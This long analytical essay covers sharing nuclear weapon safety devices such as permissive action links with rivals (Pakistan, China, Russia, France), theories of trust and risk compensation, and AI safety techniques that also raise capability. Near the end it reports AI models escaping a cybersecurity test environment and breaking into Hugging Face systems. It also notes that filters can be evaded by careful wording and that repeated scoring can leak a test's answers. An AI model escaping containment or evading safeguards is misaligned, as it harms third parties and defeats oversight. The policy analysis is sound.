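Pakistan could have taken the device apart to look for a hidden function, but finding nothing wouldn't have proved that nothing was there, especially if the device contained complicated electronics. Disarmament inspectors have the same difficulty when a host country offers them a machine it has built. They can at least ask for a second machine to take apart, and a rigged machine would mislead them about only one warhead, whereas a rigged device might have left Pakistan unable to deter India.

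Pakistan could avoid this risk by building its own locks with American advice, as France did with its warheads. According to later interviews, the talks deadlocked because the Americans asked about the design of Pakistan's weapons, while the Pakistanis wanted only the concept of the lock. Neither government is known to have published a record of them, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. Both positions were reasonable. An engineer cannot say whether a lock will resist tampering without knowing what surrounds it, and Pakistan would have been describing its warheads to a country it suspected of planning to seize or disable them.

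Lewis thinks this worry about disclosure may have mattered more to Pakistan than the kill switch. Pakistan would also have had to let its weapons scientists meet the Americans, who would then have learned the scientists' identities. Lewis also warned that Pakistani leaders might put their weapons on alert early in a crisis if they thought the Americans had learned where the weapons were.

Pakistan eventually developed its own coded devices. Kidwai called them the "functional equivalent" of PALs, but Lewis doubts this. He infers from published descriptions that a pilot or missile crew arms the weapon by entering a code from the cockpit or launcher. A thief might be able to bypass such a device, whereas modern American PALs are designed to resist bypassing. If Lewis is right, Pakistan has a code lock, which is easy to build from the general idea, but lacks the resistance to bypassing, for which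 it would have needed detailed help.

Pakistan also had a simpler protection. In peacetime it apparently stored the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the weapons, so a thief would have had to steal from two places. Lewis judged in 2010 that the arsenal was probably safe and secure from day to day, and saw no need to give Pakistan detailed PAL designs. The refusal probably did little harm while the weapons stayed disassembled, but a better lock would matter most after Pakistan had assembled them.

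### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such help

American lawyers argued that sharing PALs with Pakistan would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as well as the American law on nuclear secrets. The treaty argument rests on Article I, which limits what countries with nuclear weapons may do for others. Sanger and Broad report the lawyers' conclusion but not their reasoning, which presumably went something like this:

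1. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Pakistan's first test was in 1998, so it is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state.
2. Article I forbids the United States "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them.
3. A PAL is part of a nuclear weapon, so helping Pakistan to make or install one helps it to manufacture nuclear weapons.
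4. Sharing PALs with Pakistan would therefore breach Article I.

The first premise is correct even though Pakistan has never joined the treaty, because Article I restricts what the United States may do for any non-nuclear-weapon state.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Pakistan already knew how to build a bomb, and a lock would not help it build more bombs or more powerful ones. Article I is meant to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons, and a lock only limits who can fire a weapon that a country already has. This objection is strong for a lock that Pakistan would add to a finished warhead. It is weaker for new warheads because, by Pakistani accounts, the country installs its own locks while making the weapon. It fails for help with one-point safety, which is hard to separate from weapon design.

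Pakistan's government already had control over its weapons. A PAL would strengthen that control, but Pakistan would not be acquiring it from the United States, so the word "control" should not create another problem.

The scope of the second premise depends on how broadly one reads "in any way". According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis after the September 2001 attacks found that giving Pakistan's weapons program even protective gear would be illegal. On that reading, the fences and detectors were illegal too. The administration supplied them anyway, so it must have found a narrower reading or decided to ignore the problem, and it is unclear from the public accounts which it did. If Article I permits a fence around a warhead, the lawyers needed a further reason why it forbids a lock on one. The best candidate is that the lock becomes part of the weapon, which depends on the third premise.

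Lewis points out that determined administrations have got around the legal restrictions before, citing Nixon's help to France. That is a good precedent for American law, but a poor one for Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans helping non-nuclear-weapon states get the bomb. Because France had tested a bomb in 1960, the treaty counted it as a nuclear-weapon state even though it had not signed, so the ban did not apply.

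Article I's ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons did not apply to China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. The rest of Article I forbids transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but a lock is not a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy's reason for turning down Agnew's request in the 1980s, at least as Agnew remembered it, was therefore weak. When the Clinton administration refused China again, the reasons Sanger and Broad report were about what China might learn, and they did not depend on the treaty.

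## Whether trust between scientists decides what can be shared

American officials kept PALs from China and Pakistan mainly because they feared what each country would learn. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks there was a further obstacle: American weapons experts had never worked closely enough with their Chinese or Pakistani counterparts to explain such a device safely. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, turns this into a general theory of when a state can pass safety technology to another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

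1. Building a complex safety device takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people do not write down and mostly learn by working together.
2. A complex device is also bound up with the weapon it protects, so anyone who explains it risks exposing secrets.
3. Only experts with a record of working together trust each other enough to pass on the know-how while guarding the secrets.
4. Without such a record, a transfer of complex safety technology will therefore fail, even if both governments want it.

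In the usual explanation, which leaves out the scientists, governments help a rival if they think the benefit of making it safer outweighs the risks and political harm. Ding lists the main drawbacks: help might look like approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other states to build them, the recipient might deploy its weapons more riskily, and the leaders who offer help might be hurt politically.

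These explanations are hard to tell apart because scientists rarely get to know each other well when their governments are on bad terms. The best test would be a case where both governments had judged a complex transfer worthwhile but their experts didn't know each other. Ding would expect the transfer to fail, while the cost-benefit explanation gives no reason to expect failure.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

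Much of the evidence for the first step comes from research on weapons design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then copy. Riding a bicycle, for example, relies on tacit knowledge, because most people can do it but would find it impossible to write down how.

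The physicists who planned Los Alamos in 1942 thought they already knew most of what they needed to know. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the whole laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because engineering jobs that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

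MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One man had tried to put what designers know into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Even the best computer programs left out some of the physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. Factories also relied on designers to decide whether a flaw, such as a slight scratch on a part, mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

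MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that some of this testimony was self-interested, because it had been used to argue against a ban on nuclear testing. The history of how the bomb spread is harder to dismiss. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. They also had to create an atomic industry in that time, so missing know-how doesn't account for all of the delay.

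Livermore's early years come closer to what Ding has in mind. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were on such bad terms that it was difficult to work face to face. Livermore's first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were failures or disappointments. Distrust was only part of the reason, since Livermore had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

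The study also contains evidence against a strong version of Ding's first step. Most countries that built the bomb did so without much personal contact with an earlier program, and their first tests all seem to have worked. They recreated the tacit knowledge themselves, though it took time. Safety know-how may be similar. China claimed a successful test with insensitive explosives in 1996 without any authorized American help, and Pakistan built its own code locks. If so, when a transfer fails, the other country usually still gets a safety device, but gets it later or gets a worse one.

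### Ding's four cases

Ding compared four cases using archives and 20 interviews. He sorted the cases by how complex the technology was and how strong the ties were between the two countries' experts.

| | Weak technical ties | Strong technical ties |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | None of the four main cases |
| High complexity | China, 1990–1999, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

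The results fit the theory. Ding also argues that the cost-benefit explanation is not enough. The United States helped the Soviet Union during the fiercest technological competition of the Cold War, so hostility alone cannot explain the refusals. Even where help went ahead, some of the officials involved could not see why anyone had resisted it. John Morse, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1971 that he found it "hard to understand" why the United States had not pressed for safety talks with France earlier. Ding argues that scholars should look at how the help takes place and what kind of technology it involves, as well as at motives.

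The Soviet example refutes only a crude version of the rival explanation. The idea of coded locks was so simple that telling Moscow about it carried almost no risk, and an official weighing risks and benefits would have noticed that. Complexity matters in both explanations, because Ding argues that it makes help harder to give, while a cautious official would think it makes help riskier. The Soviet case therefore can't show which explanation is right.

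Four cases are also very few for testing a theory with two causes. The evidence on complexity comes from comparing the Soviet Union with China and Pakistan, and the evidence on ties from comparing China and Pakistan with Russia. The cases in each comparison differed in other ways too.

One of them is the date, because the simple technology was also the oldest. By the 1990s the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and American officials cited it in refusing both China and Pakistan. The United States could have separated the effect of the date from that of simplicity by offering China a simple lock of the 1962 type. As far as anyone has publicly reported, it never did. This is a problem for Ding's theory, which implies that weak ties should not have prevented such an offer. He could reply that China already knew the idea and wanted the engineering.

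### Russia was an easier case

Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and openly asking for assistance, so the cost-benefit explanation also predicts that the United States would help. Hecker adds that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45. The Americans dealt with the Russians as peers, while China clearly had more to learn. A conversation that revealed too much would have helped a Chinese weapons designer more than a Russian one, however much the scientists trusted each other.

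The history supports Ding in one respect, because the joint measurements of nuclear explosions in 1988, when the two countries were still rivals, made the later work easier. But the governments had arranged those measurements, so the ties between the scientists were partly the result of a political decision. The governments also let the WSSX agreement lapse in 2005, despite more than a decade of close ties between the scientists. The lapse doesn't contradict Ding, who treats trust as necessary but not sufficient for complex transfers.

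A more serious problem is that "complex" can mean either hard to build or closely integrated with the weapon, and the theory is about devices that are both. The joint system for monitoring Russian warhead containers was hard to build but stayed outside the warhead, so the Americans and Russians mostly avoided the problem that trust is supposed to solve. A modern PAL belongs deep inside the warhead. The technology that the United States withheld from China and Pakistan was therefore probably much more revealing than what Russia received, and this alone might explain the different outcomes.

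### What stopped the exchange with China

Ding counts China as a case of weak ties, which is fair for warhead safety, but the Chinese and American scientists did know each other. Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged most of the visits, had been in the same Copenhagen research group in 1964 as Ray Nix, who later worked at Los Alamos. Chinese physicists made long visits to the particle accelerator at Los Alamos during the 1980s. When Hecker visited Beijing in March 1994, a vice president of China's weapons academy told him that "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction".

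Hecker then tried roughly what Ding's theory recommends. He advised the Department of Energy to start with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust, and he also wanted weapon safety on the agenda. A few years later, Los Alamos proposed wider scientific work to build the trust needed for talks on weapon safety. So at least one experienced practitioner believed in this mechanism, although people who have spent years on an exchange are inclined to think that exchanges matter.

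He never found out, because Washington's limits on the program cut the Americans off from the warhead scientists. On this account, the government's caution caused the weak ties. That caution still needs explaining, and the cost-benefit explanation does so quite well.

Lack of time is not a convincing explanation either. Six years passed between the joint measurements of 1988 and the signing of WSSX, while the Chinese exchange lasted nine years by Ding's dating. The Cox report and the political uproar around it ended that exchange, and nobody has suggested that the scientists had fallen out.

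Pakistan fits the theory better. Talks on PALs reportedly deadlocked over how much Pakistan would reveal about its weapons, which is the kind of failure Ding describes. However, each government had other reasons to hesitate, so it is not clear that both wanted the transfer.

### Where France fits

France is not one of the four main cases, but it is a useful check on them. The Americans explained the principle of the PAL and kept back the details, as Ding would expect between experts who had little history together. The American help with missiles is harder for Ding's theory to explain. It involved a lot of tacit knowledge and many secrets, yet it began soon after President Nixon reversed American policy, without years of joint work beforehand. The theory covers only safety technology, but if trust between experts were the main constraint, a lack of it should have delayed the missile help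 at least as much as the safety talks.

Officials also treated missile help and nuclear safety as parts of one policy. In a March 1971 memo in the Wilson Center's archive, Kissinger set out the options on computers, missiles and nuclear safety together. *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense* (Walsh, 1974) still covered both missile help and safety talks in December 1974. In this case, the experts got to know each other after the political decision was made.

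Together, the cases support a more modest claim than Ding's. Once two governments have agreed to discuss a sensitive device, experts who know each other can probably get further and tell sooner which questions to leave alone. Whether the governments agree to talk seems to depend mostly on politics and on what they fear losing. RAND cites the history of PALs as evidence that past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Soviet part of that history is poor evidence for this, since by Ding's own account the idea was simple enough to share without much trust.

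### The risk in close contact

If Ding is even partly right, a government that wants to share complex safety technology should let its experts spend years with a rival's experts. He recognizes that this creates a dilemma, because the networks that spread safety knowledge can also leak weapons knowledge. Secrecy rules offer little protection against such leaks. A security officer can read a paper before it goes abroad but can't review unwritten know-how, which a scientist may pass on without noticing.

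Close ties do not have to be about safety. Those between the Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories mostly are not, yet they have lasted. According to Hecker, the head of China's weapons academy sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories' cities in June 2020, with a letter about their long cooperation and deep friendship.

Hecker also reports that the Chinese academy sees the loss of tacit knowledge between generations as its greatest long-term weakness, now that it can no longer hold nuclear tests. It set up a graduate school partly for this reason, and by the end of 2021 the school had 1,266 students. An American who spent several years teaching those students to judge whether a warhead was safe would help the academy with that weakness, and it is hard to see how either government could limit the lessons to safety.

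## Whether a safer rival takes greater risks

Even if the scientists taught only safety and no secrets leaked, the help could do harm. A government that trusts its safeguards may keep more weapons ready to fire, and the extra weapons may cause more accidents than the safeguards prevent. This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure makes each risky act less dangerous.

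### What happened with seat belts

The best-known research on risk compensation is about cars. American rules of 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices in new vehicles. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016) that his research assistant had compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules and couldn't find any benefit. Peltzman estimated that extra deaths among people outside the cars canceled out the lives saved inside them.

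Later researchers mostly accepted that drivers react but doubted that they react that much. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. The reaction also appears in narrower settings. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. In NASCAR races, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased.

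The car research is mildly reassuring about nuclear weapons, with two caveats. A driver with a seat belt might go a little faster, but a government could increase the number of weapons it keeps ready to fire from 20 to 400. Peltzman also argued that riskier driving harmed pedestrians, and if he was right, a country that helps a rival with nuclear safety could likewise be harmed by the risks the rival then takes.

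### Weapons in pieces and weapons on alert

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies how governments control nuclear weapons, has raised this worry about new nuclear states that keep their weapons disassembled. A warhead can't produce a nuclear explosion without its nuclear core, so a state that assembles its weapons because it now has a lock replaces a strong protection with a weaker one.

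American officials similarly feared that greater control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, according to RAND, which compares the problem to giving a driver "seatbelts and brakes". Opponents of telling Moscow about coded locks had feared the same of Soviet forces in the 1960s.

Jeffrey Lewis also warned that Pakistan might put more weapons on alert, but out of fear that American help had revealed where the weapons are, rather than confidence in the safeguards. He thought Pakistani leaders might even routinely keep a few weapons assembled and leave them out of the official count, as insurance against a surprise attack. Help with a fence or a detector could raise this fear as easily as help with a lock, and better safety engineering would not prevent it.

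### How much bolder is too much

Suppose a state keeps 20 nuclear weapons ready to fire, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. The expected number of accidents is 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.002 a year. A rival then supplies a device that cuts the risk for each weapon tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. With 20 weapons, the expected number falls to 0.0002 a year. But if the state now feels safe enough to keep 400 weapons ready, the expected number rises to 400 × 1/100,000, or 0.004 a year, which is twice what it was before the state had the device.

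If a state has *n* ready weapons, each with a yearly accident risk *p*, the expected number of accidents per year is *np*. If a shared device divides that risk by *k* and the state then multiplies its ready weapons by *g*, the expected number becomes *gn* × *p*/*k*, or *np* × *g*/*k*. Sharing therefore reduces accidents only if the factor by which ready weapons increase is smaller than the factor by which the risk falls (*g* < *k*). In the example, the break-even point is 200 ready weapons.

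The right value of *k* is smaller than the engineers' figure if the device works against only some of the dangers. A coded lock doesn't help if the conventional explosive burns in a plane crash, and no lock or sensor stops a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm. Suppose a tenth of the original risk comes from causes the device doesn't affect. The remaining risk is then 0.1 + 0.9/10, or 19 percent of the original, so *k* is about 5.3 and the break-even point drops to about 105 weapons. Even a device that worked perfectly against everything else could not raise *k* above ten.

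The usual reply to this objection is that a state would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. General Khalid Kidwai said of Pakistan's separated components, for example, that "the weapons will be ready to go in no time". During the 1999 Kargil conflict with India, the Clinton administration pressed Pakistan's prime minister to back down because it thought Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for use. Lewis expected normal security procedures to lapse at such a moment, leaving the weapons much more exposed to theft, accident and unauthorized use.

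This reply can reverse the result of the example. Suppose the state would bring out all 400 weapons in a crisis whether or not it had the device. If it spends more than about 19 days a year in crisis on average, the device reduces accidents, even though the state with the device keeps all 400 ready year-round. If hurried crews make each weapon ten times as dangerous during a crisis, the threshold falls to about two days a year, or one crisis of roughly three weeks per decade.

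However, these calculations assume that the device still works in a crisis. Lewis thought Pakistan might give the codes to field commanders in case communications failed. If everyone in the unit knows the code, the lock gives little protection, and the main effect of sharing it is a riskier peacetime posture. The reply works better for environmental sensing devices and insensitive explosives, which don't depend on a secret, although insensitive explosives are much harder to share.

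The rule also counts only accidents. Weapons on alert are quicker to use deliberately, and they may frighten a rival into raising its own alert. The decision should account for these effects too, though nobody could quantify them convincingly.

### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, asked what the United States should do about a country that is acquiring nuclear weapons despite American objections. They started from the observation that trying to stop a country by denying it critical materials makes its arsenal more likely to be unsafe if it builds one anyway.

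The players in their models are the United States and the new nuclear state. The United States can keep condemning the program in the hope that the country will give it up, attack to stop it, or concede that the country will be nuclear and help make its weapons safe. The best choice depends on three things:

- whether the United States is a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons;
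- what the other country is like, including its size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance for risk;
- how far the program has got: before it has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, or fully deployed.

Risk compensation depends heavily on the stage of the program. A state that has built a weapon but not yet deployed it is still being cautious, and a lock could lead it to deploy. Once the state has fully deployed its arsenal, *g* can't grow nearly as much, so the lock is more likely to be worth giving. But a state has the least experience handling weapons in the early stage, so that is also when it could learn the most from advice.

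Feaver and Niou treated a small enemy such as North Korea separately, as a signaling game, in which one player knows something about itself that the other tries to infer from its actions. They looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of adversary North Korea is. The United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever its type. Each tries to bring about the equilibrium it prefers. An early offer of safety help would probably make this harder for the United States, because a government that offers to make weapons safer has more or less announced that it won't bomb them.

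That same year, four American officers argued for the third option in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They recommended help only after a country already had the bomb and other options had run out. They hoped the help would also give the United States leverage to slow or reverse the program later. The three likely objections listed in their summary were that help would encourage proliferation, break laws and treaties, or disclose American secrets, and none concerned bolder deployment.

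The officers also suggested that earlier American help had arguably contributed to a perfect record of no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations. This is weak evidence that the help made arsenals safer, because China has the same record and never got American help with its warheads. Since no arsenal has had such a detonation, the record can't show which arsenals are safer than others.

### Safety knowledge in a technology race

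The break-even rule treats the recipient's reaction as a given number. Models of technology races try to explain why the reaction is large or small. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied two rival states that want to be first to use a powerful new technology, with AI weapons as their main example. The model works as follows:

1. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.
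2. Each state either waits or tries to use the technology. It can use the most capable version its knowledge allows or a less capable one that it understands better.
3. A more capable version is likelier to win the race but also likelier to cause a disaster for both states. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe.
4. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both of them −1. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the "enmity" between them, or how much each would hate to lose.

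A state that learns more can therefore use the same version of a technology at lower risk, or a higher-performing version at the same risk.

Stafford and colleagues gave a numerical example in which one state starts at level 2, the other at level 1, and enmity is fairly low (*e* = 0.3). The next table shows what happens as research makes the most capable version safer. The last column comes from solving the model with their numbers, assuming that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

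| Risk of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a less capable version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a less capable version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use the most capable version | About 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most capable version from the start | About 16% |
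| Just over 5% | The same | About 5% |

Cutting the technology's risk from 25 to 15 percent roughly quadruples the chance of disaster, because the states stop holding back. Once both are using their most capable version, they can't become any less cautious, so every further reduction in risk helps. But in this example, even the largest reduction the model allows, to just over 5 percent, leaves them slightly worse off than when the risk was high enough to deter them from using the technology.

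Sharing safety knowledge is most dangerous when the rivals are being careful and the improvement is modest. It is safest when they are already taking the greatest risks they can, which is more likely when enmity is high. Considering only risk compensation, the case for sharing a safety technique can therefore be stronger between bitter enemies than between mild competitors. Even so, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model and often raises it. Stafford and colleagues advised researchers that it may sometimes be better to hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or to make a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

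The help could also let the laggard catch up. This is good if the laggard is capable and desperate enough to gamble, because a state with more knowledge can get the same performance at less risk. In one example, the risk per attempt falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. But catching up is bad if the laggard would otherwise have stayed out of the race because it was too far behind or didn't much mind losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly supports this account. Its human participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, though they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Governments may behave differently, because they have advisers and much more to lose.

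The effects in the table are large in large part because there are few choices, so a state that becomes slightly bolder has to switch to a much riskier version. A related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues lets developers adjust performance and safety gradually. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough in that model, but that net harm requires quite restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements always help if developers are already at a "performance boundary", where going further would be prohibitively expensive. In both models, small improvements do the least good among developers who are already fairly careful. The models differ on whether the loss is likely to exceed the gain. The gradual model seems closer to how an engineering program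 makes decisions, though the nuclear choice between storing warheads and mounting them on missiles is less gradual.

More recent work suggests that safety progress might also undermine agreements to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that each choose a speed of development between zero and a maximum. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm is above a safety threshold, which rises over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which also models a race, reports that low risk in this setting sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. The firms also find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide their capabilities. A safety technique that made disasters less likely at every speed could in principle move two firms from restraint to racing.

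One possible remedy is to make help conditional on restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, because the leader stops sharing if the laggard cheats. A nuclear version might offer better locks to a state that keeps its warheads in storage. But the giver would have to verify that the warheads are in storage, and Pakistan would not even say where it sent American equipment. The threat to stop sharing also loses its force once the recipient has everything it wants. The giver could sustain such a bargain with a series of upgrades and training courses, but not with the idea of a coded lock, which it can't take back.

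RAND has the same worry about China. If AI becomes more reliable and easier to control, the Chinese military may use it for more important jobs while it is still only slightly safer. RAND thinks this could happen even if the United States shares nothing more technical than methods of managing risk. Going by the models, whether it happens depends on what is stopping China from using AI in those jobs now. A small safety improvement could remove the main obstacle if that obstacle is fear of accidents, but it makes everyone safer if China is going to use the systems regardless.

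### Whether any state has changed its posture

The clearest historical link between a safety device and bolder deployment is in the American arsenal. President Kennedy had halted shipments of nuclear weapons to NATO allies, and plans to install PALs allowed them to resume. But the United States had wanted to send the weapons all along, and had delayed as much over political control of allied bases as over accidents. When American designers began sealing nuclear cores into bombs a few years earlier, the wish for readier weapons also seems to have come first, and safety devices made the sealed designs tolerable. Both cases are still a kind of risk compensation, although nobody had given the United States the devices.

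Pakistan is the best evidence against the objection that a safer rival takes greater risks. It had used its own coded locks for several years and, as far as Lewis could tell in 2010, still did not assemble its weapons in peacetime. But Pakistan may not have trusted those locks very much, and American PALs might have made it more willing to assemble its weapons.

Pakistan enlarged its arsenal while it was receiving American help. By 2010 it had built three reactors that could together produce enough plutonium for about a dozen weapons a year. Lewis attributed the growth to an arms race with India, which is enough to explain it without assuming that locks or fences played a part.

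The Soviet case is even less informative, because nobody has shown that the American disclosure led to any Soviet locks, let alone higher alert levels. China never received the PAL, and the joint work with Russia in the 1990s happened while Russia was dismantling warheads for other reasons.

There is no well-documented case of a state putting more weapons on alert because a rival had made those weapons safer. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because governments hide their alert levels and rarely explain them. A general who wanted to deploy more missiles would cite the threat from the enemy, and might mention the new locks only to reassure the president. American officials who warned of this danger in Pakistan were making a reasonable guess about a government they couldn't observe well.

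## Which AI safety techniques also make AI more capable

Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later the head of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an American advisory body whose 2021 final report contains a version of the idea. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends building "proliferation-resistant features" into advanced AI weapons and perhaps sharing those features with Russia and China. Its examples are standard ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon.

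On a drone, such a feature could work almost exactly like a PAL. The drone won't arm until someone enters a code, and the code doesn't help it find a target. But a lock only controls people. A PAL doesn't help when a bomber catches fire, and a lock on an AI system doesn't help when the rightful operator switches the system on and it then does something nobody wanted. Much of the worry about AI concerns failures of that kind.

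To prevent that kind of failure, engineers have to change how the system itself behaves, and safety is harder to separate from performance in an AI system than in a warhead. Preventing a warhead from going off by accident doesn't make it more powerful, but making an AI system reliably do what its operator intends makes it a better product or weapon as well as a safer one. A technique would therefore deserve Matheny's name only if it did well on the same questions as nuclear help: whether it improves the rival's systems, what it exposes, and whether it makes the rival bolder.

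### How safety research can improve a rival's AI

RAND describes three ways safety work can make AI more capable. Some techniques do it directly, some can serve a second purpose, and some research produces an insight that later proves useful for something else.

RAND's example of a safety technique that directly makes AI more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Raters can reward a chatbot for refusing to explain how to poison someone, and also for clearer explanations and better computer code. RAND adds that the technique can instill Chinese Communist Party ideology as readily as the values of freedom and equality.

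RLHF has no separate safety component that a government could share while holding back the rest. Explaining the basic procedure would reveal very little, because researchers published it years ago. But developers keep their rater instructions, data and training details to themselves. A rival that got these could make its models more useful as well as safer, and would probably trust them with more work.

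Tests for dangerous capabilities, which specialists call evaluations, can also help developers make models more capable. Evaluators might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, and a developer can train a model on the same tasks to make it better at hacking. The methods evaluators use to get a model's best performance may be even more useful to developers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

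A government could keep the answers to a test secret and let a rival submit its own, but the scores could still reveal the answers. Suppose a test of weapons knowledge has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the rival sees the questions and its total score. It can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After 100 submissions, it knows every answer. The government could report only a pass or a fail, as an information barrier does, but it would also have to limit the number of attempts.

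How a test affects a rival's boldness depends on the result. A bad score gives the rival a reason to hold a model back, and a good score may encourage it to release the model.

RAND cites interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, as an example of work that leads to unexpected insights. Its "mechanistic" branch aims to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, largely so that developers have evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. RAND reports that in a few cases, such insights inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made the systems more efficient. The changes did not make the systems safer, but they made them accessible to developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that American export controls cut off from advanced hardware.

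An official reviewing a paper before publication could foresee that a hacking test might become training material, but hardly anyone could predict which finding about the inside of a network will suggest a more efficient one. RAND mentions only a few such cases in a large body of research, so the average paper probably reveals very little that would make AI more capable. Sharing the tools also need not expose the giver's models, because a rival can apply a published method to its own models, as Russian specialists could use the American solvent for removing explosives at their own sites.

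### Protection around the model

Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring customers' accounts. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't make the model any better at answering other questions. But someone who knows exactly what triggers the filter can word a request to slip past it, so explaining the filter in detail carries some of the same risk as explaining how a late PAL works. Sharing ways to test such safeguards looks safer. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI would avoid some of the risks of evaluating the models themselves. Good filters can still make developers bolder, because a developer may release a model that it would otherwise have kept back.

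A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers can protect weights with encryption, restricted access and special hardware, which is the closest AI equivalent of nuclear security. A system that let weights run only on approved machines would also be fairly similar to the PAL, since a stolen copy would be useless.

Protecting a model's weights from theft does not make the model more capable. Each company has to keep the details of its defenses secret, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards, along with ways for an outsider to check the defenses without seeing the weights. They point to international standards for cryptography, which let countries cooperate while keeping their own secure versions. Better security also makes a rival's laboratories harder to spy on, so a government that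 depends on such spying might prefer not to help, even if the same weaknesses let criminals steal the weights.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other developers or the public what went wrong. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, its models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the European Union's AI regulators, and that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

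Such a report can prompt other developers to check their own test environments without making anyone's model more capable. If it describes the escape too precisely, it also shows attackers where to look, so the company may need to leave out holes that are still open. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

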